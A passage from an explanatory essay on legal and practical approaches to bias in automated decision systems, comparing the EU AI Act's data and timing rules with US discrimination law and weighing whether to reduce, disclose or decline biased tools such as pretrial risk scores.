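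Two of the conditions could make auditing harder. The developer is not allowed to give other parties access to the sensitive data, so an outside auditor might have to send in a test program and receive only the totals. The developer must also delete the data once the bias is corrected, so it may have to ask people for their ethnicity again when a new version of the model needs testing. These are reasonable ways to protect privacy, but a developer should plan for them before collecting any data.

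Article 4a allows most organisations to look for bias but does not require them to. A city office whose software is not high-risk could ask users about their ethnic origin to test for bias, but it could also lawfully never test.

### When the rules start to apply

Developers do not have to comply with Article 10 yet. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The duties will apply from 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring software. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The European Union said it postponed them mainly because standards and national authorities were behind schedule. The permission to use sensitive data applies sooner, so that developers can prepare.

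A further exemption covers systems already on the market. A company that lawfully sells at least one unit of a high-risk system before the duties begin can keep selling the same model without meeting those duties until it significantly changes the design. This may give companies a reason to release systems early and avoid redesigning them. A hiring tool trained on skewed ratings could stay on sale for years, while a competitor that redesigned its tool to reduce bias would have to meet the full requirements.

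### A different test in US discrimination law

US discrimination law primarily concerns decisions, not datasets. As Schwartz and colleagues explained in 2022, courts recognise two main kinds of unlawful discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a trait such as race or sex. Disparate impact means that a seemingly neutral rule disproportionately harms one group. An employer can defend such a rule as necessary for the job but can still lose if a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same purpose.

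Federal guidelines for hiring offer a rough test for disparate impact, the four-fifths rule. Divide a group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. A result below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, and ETSI's data metrics use the same cut-off. Courts have also asked whether chance could explain the difference, and the two tests can disagree:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Ratio | Probability of so large a gap by chance |
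|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 men and 50 women apply | 30% | 20% | 0.67 | About 25% |
| 50,000 men and 50,000 women apply | 30% | 29% | 0.97 | Below 0.1% |

The small employer fails the four-fifths rule with a gap that may be due to chance, while the large one easily passes with a gap that is almost certainly real. In 2022, federal appeals courts disagreed on whether a plaintiff must show that a difference is large enough to matter in practice as well as statistically significant.

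A dataset could satisfy Article 10 and still produce a model that fails the American test, because accurate and representative records can carry past discrimination into new decisions. A model trained on data that fails Article 10 might also pass the American test by selecting men and women at equal rates, even if it chooses badly within both groups.

The search for alternatives is the most useful part of the American approach for an auditor, because finding a better measure shows that the bias in the original can be avoided. The ACLU wants every audit to include such a search. In the programme for patients with complex illnesses, for example, the developer could have defended the prediction of cost as accurate, but the same records contained a better measure of need.

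Disability law also protects people from harms that subgroup testing can miss. Suppose a tool scores recorded interviews, and applicants with disabilities get the same average score as everyone else. An applicant with a stammer may still score badly because of it and lose a job she could do well. As Schwartz and colleagues point out, removing the gap between groups does not necessarily prevent this, and the employer may have to offer her a different kind of interview.

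American law can also make bias harder to correct. Most methods for reducing bias use information about race or sex. Using it, for example to reweight a lender's records by race, may be legally risky where the law forbids treating individuals differently on those grounds. According to the ACLU, US rules in 2021 barred lenders from collecting such information except for mortgages. Lenders therefore often infer race from surnames and addresses, and wrong guesses can hide part of a gap between racial groups. The EU's Article 4a avoids this problem by letting developers ask people for the information under strict conditions.

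### The case for reducing, disclosing or declining

Schwartz and colleagues argue for reducing bias on the grounds that every system has some. If any bias ruled out a tool, organisations would have to reject tools that are fairer than the people or procedures they would replace. The city office would have faced this choice over language C if none of its clerks had been able to read it.

The case for disclosure, which Gebru and colleagues support, is that a buyer knows the setting better than the maker of a dataset or model and can judge whether a stated weakness matters there. But disclosure has to include the facts that reveal the bias. Schwartz and colleagues describe an advertisement for science and engineering jobs that was meant to reach men and women equally. Over 20% more men saw it, because the software minimised costs and women cost more to advertise to. Publishing the number of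 men and women who saw the advertisement would have exposed the problem, whereas the code would have shown only a program that saves money.

The ACLU argues that some decisions do so much damage when they are wrong, and rest on such poor records, that repairing or disclosing the bias is not enough and the tool should not be used. Its leading example is software that helps judges decide whether to keep a defendant in jail before trial. It wants courts to stop using these tools or urgently re-examine them. An innocent person can lose a job or a home because of a wrong decision, so the example is a demanding test of repair, disclosure and declining to use a tool.

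A dataset can be hard to repair when its label covers more than the outcome that matters. The ACLU argues that only preventing flight or violent crime could justify holding someone before trial, but most tools predict any new arrest or any missed court date. Suppose a court releases 1,000 people, 150 miss a hearing, and only 15 of them have fled. A tool trained on missed hearings learns mostly from the 135 who forgot the date or had no transport. The developer could count only the 15 who fled as positive cases, but that is too few to train a model or measure its errors for each group.

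Arrest records also reflect unequal policing. If 20% of each of two groups reoffend, and police catch 60% of the offenders in one group and 40% in the other, the recorded reoffending rates will be 12% and 8%. A developer who knew the two catch rates could correct for them, but usually nobody knows them. The records also don't show what people kept in jail would have done if judges had released them. Collecting more records of the same kind would not fix either problem.

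Disclosure would help a defence lawyer challenge the tool, but it would help the judge less. A judge who knows that the tool wrongly flags one group more often still cannot tell from that whether it is wrong about the person in court. The defendant also cannot choose another tool. Schwartz and colleagues warn against relying on professionals to catch a system's errors, because people tend to trust automated results and may use them as cover for their own biases.

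Declining to use the tools has a weakness too, because judges still have to decide without them, and their errors may be larger and harder to measure. The ACLU's letter does not compare decisions made with and without a score, so it does not prove that removing the tools would leave fewer people wrongly in jail. But the burden of proof should fall on those who want to use the tools, because they are asking a court to take away someone's freedom based on a prediction they cannot show to be accurate for the outcomes that matter. On this evidence, declining is the best response for detention decisions until somebody collects better records.

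The same records could still be good enough for another purpose. A court could use the prediction of missed hearings to decide who gets a text reminder or a free bus ticket. The label would fit that purpose, since the help is meant for people who forget hearings or lack transport, and a person flagged by mistake would lose nothing. The court would still have to check that the tool did not overlook some groups who need help.

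Cost can also be a reason to drop a system. The ACLU describes how Idaho's Medicaid programme, which pays for health care for people on low incomes, began using an automated system to set benefits. Officials did little to check the system beforehand and ignored the warnings that emerged. It cut many people's benefits, staff could not explain why, and the programme was brought into line with the law only after a lawsuit. The ACLU advises counting oversight, safeguards and compensation for mistakes as part of a system's cost, and dropping the system if they exceed the savings. The city office reached a similar conclusion about language C.

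People also disagree about who should decide what is acceptable. The ACLU notes that early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when some prisoners could qualify for release, the US Bureau of Prisons changed the score that counted as "low risk". People who would have qualified a year earlier no longer did, although the assessment tool was the same. Choosing such a cut-off is a policy decision, and the ACLU wants policymakers to make it openly, with the people affected taking part. The AI Act mostly leaves the first judgment of what is "acceptable" to the developer, which has a financial interest in selling the product.
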